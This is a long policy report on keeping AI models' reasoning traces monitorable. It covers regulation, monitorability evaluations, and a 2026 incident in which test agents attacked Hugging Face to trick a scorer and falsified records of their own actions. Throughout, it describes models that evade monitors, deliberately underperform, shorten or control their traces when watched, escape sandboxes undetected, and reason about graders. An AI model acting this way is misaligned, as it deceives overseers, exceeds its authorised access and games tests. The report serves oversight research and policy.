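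The accord could still help protect traces. Auditors will assess whether each company's controls operate as intended, and the companies are writing the standards for those controls now. If a company listed "no grader may read the trace" among its controls, its auditor could check whether the company complied. Without such a control, the auditor could approve all the company's controls even if its traces deteriorated.

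Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could adopt an industry-wide monitorability test, but in September it was still under discussion.

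### The EU's model report

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. They can show compliance by signing the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies covered by the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

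Signatories to that chapter must send the EU's AI Office a model report by the time a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of external evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that people outside the company can assess the work.

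A duty to report evaluations isn't a duty to run a particular test of monitorability, so The Next Web goes too far in describing this as turning the 2025 position paper's request into an official filing. The code's safety chapter mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure. The samples may not reveal much either. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including a case. The Next Web also points out that only inputs and outputs remain once a model stops reasoning in text.

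If a company tells the AI Office in its report that a model is acceptably safe partly because a monitor reads the model's reasoning, the office can ask for evidence that the monitor works, and the company has to revise the report if that justification weakens. A company whose safety case relies little on traces, as Anthropic's did, largely avoids this scrutiny.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers the most direct way to make a company's own commitments legally binding. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

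The legal status of a commitment can therefore depend on where a company publishes it. OpenAI's policy on training pressure is a statement of intent in a blog post, but the company would have a legal duty to follow it if it were in OpenAI's SB 53 framework. The policy would clearly fit there, because the law requires each framework to cover risks from a model's internal use, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework already named automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a possible safeguard, but a plan to monitor reasoning is a weaker commitment than a promise to keep it monitorable.

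A company can still amend its framework, but it has to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law doesn't stop a company from weakening a commitment. It makes the change public, which helps only if someone is paying attention.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception would probably protect a company that tested its graders properly, announced that none of them could read the traces, and later found an obscure bug. A company that made the same announcement without testing would find it harder to call its statement reasonable. This gives companies some reason to run checks such as the swap test before they make claims.

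Vague wording protects a company even more. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that it was "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures". To prove this misleading, someone would have to show that a pressure was both significant and direct, and that OpenAI's confidence was unjustified. A statement such as "No grader received the trace, except in the cases listed below" would be more valuable because it would be much easier to disprove.

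Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the main requirements. A company would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's approach. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the think tank Third Way, both laws require incident reports and transparency reports that include risk assessments. Neither law specifically requires developers to keep their models' reasoning readable.

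Both laws could also lose their force if Congress overrides state rules on AI, as some members have tried to do. Such proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws. Experts disagree about what that phrase means, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, but at a minimum it describes laws that don't single out AI. SB 53, the state law best suited to enforcing a promise about traces, does single out AI, so it is among the laws most vulnerable to being overridden.

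### Misleading customers and investors

Older laws on deception would be more likely to survive. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A bank that bought an AI agent because the seller falsely said it monitored the agent's reasoning might have a good case. It would be harder to show that an ordinary chatbot user had relied on a technical blog post.

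The current administration may also have little interest in bringing such cases. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed agencies that could deal with bad actors after signing the accord.

Securities law protects investors from false or misleading statements about facts that matter to a company's value. It is becoming more relevant because Anthropic has filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Duball, citing Reuters, reports that the prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of harm from models' autonomous capabilities. Such warnings help protect a company because investors who were told about a risk can't easily claim they didn't know about it. The warnings offer less protection if the company describes a problem as possible when it knows the problem has already happened.

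Promises about the future are hard to enforce under either kind of law. If a company misses a goal it announced, the announcement was false only if the company never meant to pursue the goal. Courts also tend to treat phrases such as "core goal" as too general for anyone to rely on. A dated statement about how a company trained a particular model is a much better basis for a case.

### Evidence after an incident

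After an AI system causes harm, investigators need to know what it was doing and why. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. A company could therefore report an incident on time and still have no reasoning trace that is useful to investigators.

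Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that capability gains must not come at the expense of "scrutability". Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which says he advised the EU's AI Office on the code of practice. The article, published in *Lawfare* in November, starts from the incidents of summer 2026, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own.

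That incident has led to a class action against OpenAI in a California court. Duball reports that the plaintiffs allege a breach of the state's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. In cases like this, a readable trace could help show what an agent was trying to do and whether its developer could have stopped it. Without one, a court would have to judge from the agent's actions, which may look much the same whether the agent made a mistake or followed a plan.

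Lawsuits could also discourage companies from keeping readable traces. Plaintiffs could use a trace that records a plan to break into a server as evidence against the developer, so a company's lawyers might prefer a model that writes less down. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to keep traces for a fixed period. They could also let courts draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer chose a design that left no readable record.

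## The problem: how far monitorability has fallen, and whether a promise could slow the fall

Even a legally binding promise would achieve little if overseers could no longer learn anything from reasoning traces. They can still learn something, but the published results worsened sharply during 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor. By November 2026 it was forecasting a continued decline, and in December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

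### OpenAI's baseline of December 2025

OpenAI built a suite of 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, to measure how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour. In an intervention test, like the planted hints described earlier, the monitor has to work out why a change to the prompt altered the model's behaviour. For example, the prompt for a cybersecurity question might include a warning that the company won't deploy the model if it has advanced knowledge of the subject. In one trace from this test, the model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In a process test, the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model followed one of them. In an outcome test, the researchers already know what the model did. If its code passes the tests for an impossible coding task, for example, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to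 find evidence of that.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on the suite, scored the monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of misbehaviour caught × share of good behaviour cleared

They call this g-mean². A monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. They chose it because models misbehave at different rates, which distorts more familiar measures. If a monitor catches 99% of cheats and clears 99% of honest attempts, its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, is 0.99 when half the attempts are cheats but about 0.66 when one in a hundred is. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

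But a monitor with a high score can still be impractical. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, the same excellent monitor raises about 100 false alarms for every real case it catches.

On this measure, most frontier models were "fairly monitorable". A monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Longer traces were more informative. Monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the worst result. Two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced monitorability. Guan and colleagues also trained some models with direct pressure on the trace to check that the suite would detect the harm, and it did.

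Larger models were already a concern because they do more computation for each token, which leaves more room for unwritten reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, the computation used to learn to predict text, and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could generally match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI called the drawback of using the smaller model a monitorability tax. But it trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

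The suite has limits that matter for any rule based on it. Each test covers one kind of behaviour, in a setting the model may recognise as a test. A better-behaved model gives the researchers fewer cases to score. Guan and colleagues also warned that monitorability was "generally quite low" when the monitor saw only actions or a short trace. That warning mattered more once models began to write less.

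### How well models can control what they write

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* examined whether a model could deliberately reshape its trace to get past a monitor. Tomek Korbak and three colleagues built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing problems from established benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as reasoning in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. They defined a model's chain-of-thought controllability as the share of traces in which it complied.

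The 13 models tested scored very low, between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so they hadn't simply misunderstood. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control over their traces, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both reduced it. One open model with 7 billion parameters lost more than 90% of its score during training. These declines were reassuring because they suggested that the methods companies were using to improve reasoning would also make traces harder to manipulate.

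Controllability is only a proxy, because a model that can write in lowercase on request can't necessarily hide a plan, and one that could hide a plan might never try. The test also misses the damage from direct pressure, which can make traces uninformative even if the model isn't deliberately controlling them. OpenAI described the test as a canary and said it would report the scores in future system cards. The early warning it was meant to give came six months later.

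### GPT-6 Astra

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model was better at controlling its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The 60.9% isn't directly comparable with the March maximum of 15.4%, because the March scores weren't limited to traces of that length. The comparison among the three models is fairer, but if anything it understates the change, because it leaves out the effect of Astra's tendency to write shorter traces, which are easier to control.

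Scores on the monitorability suite also fell, but unevenly. On some tests, Astra's trace was about as informative to a monitor as Sol's. The largest falls were in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. This is worse than an equal decline everywhere, because in those cases a model might have an incentive to leave something out of its trace.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. On certain sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. In some cases it tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew it was being monitored, which Sol had not done. Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that Astra could shorten its trace disproportionately when it knew of a monitor, but that monitors that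 could see both its trace and its actions still worked reliably.

OpenAI found no sign of steganography, which here means hiding the reasoning for one task inside text that appears to be about another. Astra could solve an extra mathematics problem while working on another task, but a monitor looking for such problems always detected them. OpenAI therefore suggested that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

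This is probably too generous. A task may require written reasoning without requiring any of it to be incriminating. Someone planning a burglary who knew the police would read their notebook could still write down the bus times and the price of a ladder, and keep the purpose in their head. Similarly, a model could use its trace for the hard but innocent parts of a plan. The mathematics test can't rule this out, because the hard task in that test was also the forbidden one.

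### The results of November and December

OpenAI's lifecycle study of 10 November examined how each stage of building a model affects monitorability. It used two proxies, controllability and how much a model can do without a reasoning trace. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI acknowledged that both proxies are imperfect. A model may be able to solve a hard problem silently and still write everything down, so the proxies are a better guide to what monitors could miss than to what they do miss.

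AISI's figures come from testing models before release. In May 2026 Jordan Taylor, who works at AISI, described oversight as "pretty decent", a personal view that AISI didn't necessarily share. Taylor thought monitors could usually catch deliberate misbehaviour, and that the main future problem was the growth of models' abilities. By 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight depends on had weakened, "some faster than we anticipated".

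The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the model took. When AISI contributed a similar, earlier estimate to the Astra card, it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. Mathematics is also an imperfect stand-in for planning sabotage, which may call for quite different reasoning.

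AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models leave content out without being asked in ordinary use.

AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, without raising an alarm. In the weakest of these, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, identified only by the codename DERWENT, managed 32%. But AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most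 complex operations.

The monitor in this experiment saw only actions, so the result isn't evidence that traces have become less informative. If anything, traces are more valuable when actions reveal less. OpenAI had found the opposite trend with Astra, whose misbehaviour was somewhat easier to detect from actions than that of earlier models. The results may differ because the models and tests were different, and a company shouldn't assume that its action monitors will catch what its trace monitors start to miss.

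Models are also increasingly alert to testing. In one set of pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that an evaluator was reading it. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, so the decline isn't confined to OpenAI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the decline matters now because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and an incident during AISI's own testing showed that they sometimes don't. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

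### What caused the decline

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mainly to greater intelligence, rather than to direct pressure on the trace or to the model's architecture. It has some evidence for this, as Korbak found that across a few generations of OpenAI's models, controllability was strongly correlated with how capable the models were without a trace. A plausible mechanism is that a more capable base model has less need to write down intermediate steps.

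draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for that mechanism. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and companies have spent years trying to lower it. As it falls, models reliably become able to do more without writing their reasoning down. This is bad news for anyone drafting a commitment, because no developer is likely to promise to stop improving its base models.

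But ordinary progress doesn't seem to explain all of Astra's decline. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an automated summary of draganover's post, points out that OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which makes Astra look closer to the trend. When the post refitted the line using only earlier models, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. If that figure is right, something besides a better base model probably contributed, unless the benchmark problems had leaked into Astra's training data. A correlation across a few model generations can't separate the possible causes, because companies change size, data, training and design at the same time.

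Reinforcement learning is one possible cause. In March, more reinforcement learning had made models worse at controlling their traces. But during Astra's training, controllability rose, which Korbak said hadn't happened with previous models. More of the same training should not have reversed the effect, so either the training had changed or it works differently on a more capable model. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released Astra.

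In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) offered indirect pressure from supervised messages as a possible explanation. Newer models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, many of which the company has to supervise. Pachocki also thinks models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.

Model-generated data could have a similar effect by passing on older models' habits. Pretraining text also contains more and more discussion of how companies monitor traces, so a model might learn about monitoring before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI didn't address this second possibility in its initial explanation of Astra's decline.

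Direct pressure looks less likely, although OpenAI has made mistakes of the same kind as Anthropic and Google. It accidentally graded the traces of some models during reinforcement learning, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* was mostly favourable. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

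Astra's architecture remains disputed. Hashim notes that Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's but didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. OpenAI says the design had little effect on monitorability, and the arithmetic tests described earlier don't settle the question.

Greater capability probably explains much of the decline, but it isn't separate from companies' decisions, because they choose how to obtain it, whether through larger base models, longer reinforcement learning, more model-generated data or looped designs. It would be better news if OpenAI were wrong about Astra, because a company can correct a bad training recipe more easily than it can give up capability.

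### Whether a promise could slow the fall

A promise not to damage traces may seem pointless if capability alone makes them less informative. Astra is the best evidence for this objection. OpenAI had said it would aim to avoid significant direct pressure on the trace, and as far as it knows it did, but monitorability fell anyway. A ban on training against traces, even if followed perfectly, might therefore have made little difference to Astra's monitorability.

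The objection is much weaker against some other forms of commitment. The table compares how three of them would deal with each possible cause.

| Possible cause | Ban on training against traces | Limit on opaque serial depth | Gate based on test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better base models | No effect | Little effect | Can hold back the model |
| Spillover from supervising messages | No effect | No effect | Can hold back the model |
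| Model-generated data | Stops selective filtering and editing, but not inherited habits | No effect | Can hold back the model |
| Looped or latent designs | No effect | Stops designs above the limit | Can hold back the model |
| Direct grading of traces | Prohibits it | No effect | Works only if the tests detect the damage |

A ban and a depth limit prevent less than the gate, but they would still stop companies from doing avoidable damage to monitorability, even if some decline is unavoidable.

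A promise that only slows the decline can still give researchers useful time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that traces stop being useful once a model can do work that would take a person eight hours without writing out its reasoning, and that the best model can now do 40 minutes' worth. The gap is twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings. If the ability doubles every four months, the gap closes in about 14 months; if a commitment stretches the doubling time to six months, it closes in about 21 or 22. The extra seven months would be valuable if researchers used them to develop another way of overseeing models, but nearly worthless otherwise.

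Companies also have some control over monitorability after training. OpenAI's results from December 2025 suggest that they could use a smaller model with a longer trace for sensitive work. They could also question a model about what it has just done. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the trace the model wrote while answering. Monitorability improved, particularly for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The answers alone helped less. Both methods require extra computing, and OpenAI tested them on models that were less able to control their traces than Astra. Astra couldn't make its trace more informative when OpenAI asked it to, which is a bad sign for any method that relies on the model's cooperation.

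The think-tank report *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* came with published doubts from one of its authors. The author had asked a varied group of technical AI safety researchers how much latent reasoning might improve efficiency by the time AI matched human abilities in general. The median estimate was tenfold, but the answers varied enormously. The author guessed that companies would probably abandon readable reasoning if the advantage exceeded about threefold. Both figures are very rough, because the survey was informal and nobody had yet built the technology at scale.

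The author also worried that a temporary commitment might backfire. Companies might hold back from latent reasoning for several years while their computing power keeps growing. If the agreement then collapsed, they could all apply that computing power to latent reasoning at once, and AI abilities might jump suddenly and dangerously. Without an agreement, the change might come in smaller steps that people could study. The author was undecided but guessed that preserving readable traces was still worthwhile.

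The backfire argument depends on companies doing little research on latent designs during the pause. If they continued that work in private, they would already know roughly what to expect, although outsiders might not. Redwood Research's proposal to report the share of research spent on these designs would help show outsiders how much of this work continued. A commitment could also be relaxed gradually, for instance by raising a depth limit in steps and requiring new tests after each one.

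### Whether the technique is worth protecting

Some people who work on AI safety think that protecting traces is the wrong goal. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September 2026 that reading traces was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. Achiam thought the effort to protect traces had been worthwhile, but opposed a principle that they must stay legible to people. Achiam argued that strategies based on this principle would eventually fail, and that coordinating the whole industry around something so brittle would be a mistake.

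Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, agreed that trace monitoring would eventually break and argued for preserving monitorability itself, whatever the method. Roon preferred interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, and predicted that within a year monitors based on it would match or beat trace monitors in every respect.

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, while it is useful and has no replacement. Shavit also disputed that the technique was fundamentally unsound, because researchers, many of them at OpenAI, had developed ways to measure how reliable it was. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the trace the best current tool for both safety and interpretability. Nanda wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but was worried that companies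 would keep adding loops.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research didn't expect strong, working interpretability within a year. He thought methods based on a model's internals might become more useful than trace monitoring by then, but perhaps only because the traces would have lost nearly all their value. He was also uneasy about relying on one AI system to decode another's internal numbers, since people would struggle to check the result.

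The case for keeping traces seems stronger for now, largely because they have proved useful in real incidents. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' traces. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken internal monitoring, but their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning. A judge or a minister can also read a trace, whereas interpretability results usually need an expert to explain them.

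Achiam's argument is much stronger as a warning about false assurance. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong, which is when overseers most need the trace. Korbak and colleagues' position paper and the Frontier Model Forum's brief both recommended using trace monitoring only alongside other safety methods, but a company under pressure to release a model may rely on whichever evidence looks best.

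Astra's safety evidence shows how this could happen. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may be right. But a monitor that caught 90% of one model's misbehaviour and 45% of another's would also raise half as many flags for the second, even if both behaved equally badly. A fall in detection that large is unlikely if the monitor can also see the model's actions, but a smaller one could still account for part of the drop in flags.

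OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it measured how often Astra reasons about its graders instead of the task. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the section on this measurement to stress that it counted only what the model wrote in its trace. A low count could mean that the model rarely reasons about its graders, or that it no longer writes that reasoning down.

A commitment to protect traces could make this problem worse if companies treated compliance as proof of safety. One way to prevent that would be to also limit how companies use the traces. Before citing a clean trace as evidence that a model is safe, a company would have to show, by testing that same model, that the model couldn't do the harmful task without writing something a monitor would recognise. OpenAI's own results suggest that the company couldn't show this for Astra's deliberate underperformance on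 tests.

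## The politics: the cost of staying monitorable and the events of 2026

A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit, because an accident it prevents would also have hurt its rivals and the public. Companies therefore have reason to want a shared rule but also to break it. In 2026, an attack by OpenAI's own agents and a dispute over the design of GPT-6 Astra drew far more attention to this problem, which led to an agreement on outside audits but not on reasoning traces.

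### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable. OpenAI's December 2025 study looked at one version of it. A company could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller, more monitorable one that reasons for longer, which takes more computation per answer. Using that extra computation for longer reasoning by the large model would give a slightly more capable system, and the tax is the difference in capability. OpenAI didn't count the extra waiting time, which could matter a good deal to customers.

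Reading the traces also costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. A company could save that money by leaving its readable traces unread, but then it would gain little from them.

The biggest sacrifice in staying monitorable may be the designs a company has to turn down. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a twofold to tenfold advantage. One think-tank author guessed that companies would abandon readable reasoning at a threefold advantage, which is within that range.

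Other evidence suggests a smaller advantage. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the day after the first reports on Astra's design, notes that the largest looped model in the academic literature uses only two loops. It also cites a finding that running a block of layers twice made a model perform as if it had about 1.38 times as many parameters. One reader replied that looping mainly saves memory. If these figures hold for frontier models, companies would lose fairly little performance by giving up a few loops. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they would lose by giving up latent reasoning altogether.

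Kahn mentions that hidden reasoning also appeals to companies because competitors can't train their own models on it. This is a weak reason to choose an unreadable design, because a company can withhold a readable trace from its customers.

### An invented example with three developers

Suppose three developers sell similar models. The numbers here are invented. Each developer gains 4 from keeping its own model monitorable, because it finds faults sooner and can reassure customers. It also gains 2 from each rival that does the same, because an accident at any one developer would damage all three. If all three stay monitorable, each gets 4 + 2 + 2, minus the tax. If none does, each gets 0.

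| Tax | All three stay monitorable | Two stay and one leaves | None stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 each | 3 each for the two, 4 for the one that left | 0 each |
| 6 | 2 each | 0 each for the two, 4 for the one that left | 0 each |
| 9 | −1 each | −3 each for the two, 4 for the one that left | 0 each |

If the tax is 3, the developers don't need an agreement. Each gains 4 from its own monitorability and loses 3 to the tax, so it does better by staying monitorable whatever its rivals do.

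With a tax of 6, all three developers gain from an agreement, since each gets 2 instead of 0. But a developer that breaks the agreement while the others keep it gets 4. With a tax of 9, every developer would be worse off than with no agreement, even if all of them kept it, so none would sign. A law could still be worthwhile if the public gained more than 1 from each monitorable developer, since that would outweigh the developers' losses.

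The middle case shows why it matters who signs. If only two of the three developers join, each gets 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, the same as with no agreement, while the third gets 4 without joining. Breaches also have to be visible. A developer that leaves secretly gets 4 instead of 2 until its rivals notice, but if they then leave too, it gets 0 from then on. Quick detection therefore makes cheating a net loss for any developer that cares about the future.

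Delaney and colleagues similarly match the type of agreement to the size of the tax. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of them explains that voluntary commitments might be enough if the tax is low. If it is higher, a government could require monitorable reasoning or refuse to buy AI systems without it. If such rules would drive research overseas, an international agreement might be necessary.

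The tax and the benefits can both change. Better looped designs would raise the tax, and cheaper ways to train readable models would lower it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the same small flaw in a model's alignment does more harm as the model becomes more capable. If that is right, a developer would gain more from keeping its own models monitorable, and the problem might become more like the one in the first row of the table.

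### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release could hack. The company had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and it had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Some agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident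 two days later.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning traces. The traces helped explain why the agents acted as they did. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the traces was one of the only ways to piece the events together.

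The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. But they didn't appear to try to manipulate their reasoning traces, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why. It suggests that, because OpenAI tries not to train on traces, the agents may have learned that no scorer would read them. If so, OpenAI's restraint in training is part of the reason investigators had honest evidence to read. Another explanation METR offers is that the agents picked up the idea from the published paper describing the test.

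The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the scope, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited the published version to thirty direct quotations from the traces. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### A focusing event with a different lesson

The attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden, rare and harmful. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls it a "major warning shot" and possibly the last. But the damage was hard to see or picture, which makes the attack more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

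The attack is an awkward argument for protecting traces, because the traces were readable but OpenAI hadn't extended its monitoring to every test of this kind. Staff also missed an earlier chance to act. On 27 June, a security alert led them to agents using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The obvious lesson was to watch more closely and build stronger barriers.

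OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

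These changes were costly, but promising to read more traces does not commit OpenAI to keeping them readable. OpenAI announced the expanded monitoring on 18 August. Sixteen days later, it published results showing that Astra's traces revealed less than its predecessor's.

Astra also provides some evidence that companies will follow a costly rule if they wrote it down beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, required stronger safeguards in that case, so the company slowed Astra's development. OpenAI has published no comparable threshold for monitorability.

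### The employees' statement

In the same month as the attack, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. At least four of them (Jakub Pachocki, Mark Chen, Wojciech Zaremba and Anca Dragan) had also co-written the 2025 position paper on reasoning traces. The signatories described much the same problem as the one in the middle row of the table, where every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate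 before the government got involved.

The statement made it easier for senior staff to talk openly about coordination, which until then had mostly been a subject for think tanks. But it didn't mention reasoning traces or set any rules for companies, so a developer could support it and still build a looped model.

### The dispute over Astra's design

In early September, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, Astra's developer "seems to be violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it much further.

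Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) also reported the remark. He added the comparison with GPT-4's depth described earlier. His worry makes sense. If companies stay monitorable only because they believe their rivals are, a false report that one has stopped can end the arrangement as easily as a true one.

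The reply calmed many people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report very bad if true, then called Pachocki's clarification great news. But the reassurance depended on one executive's word, which outsiders couldn't check.

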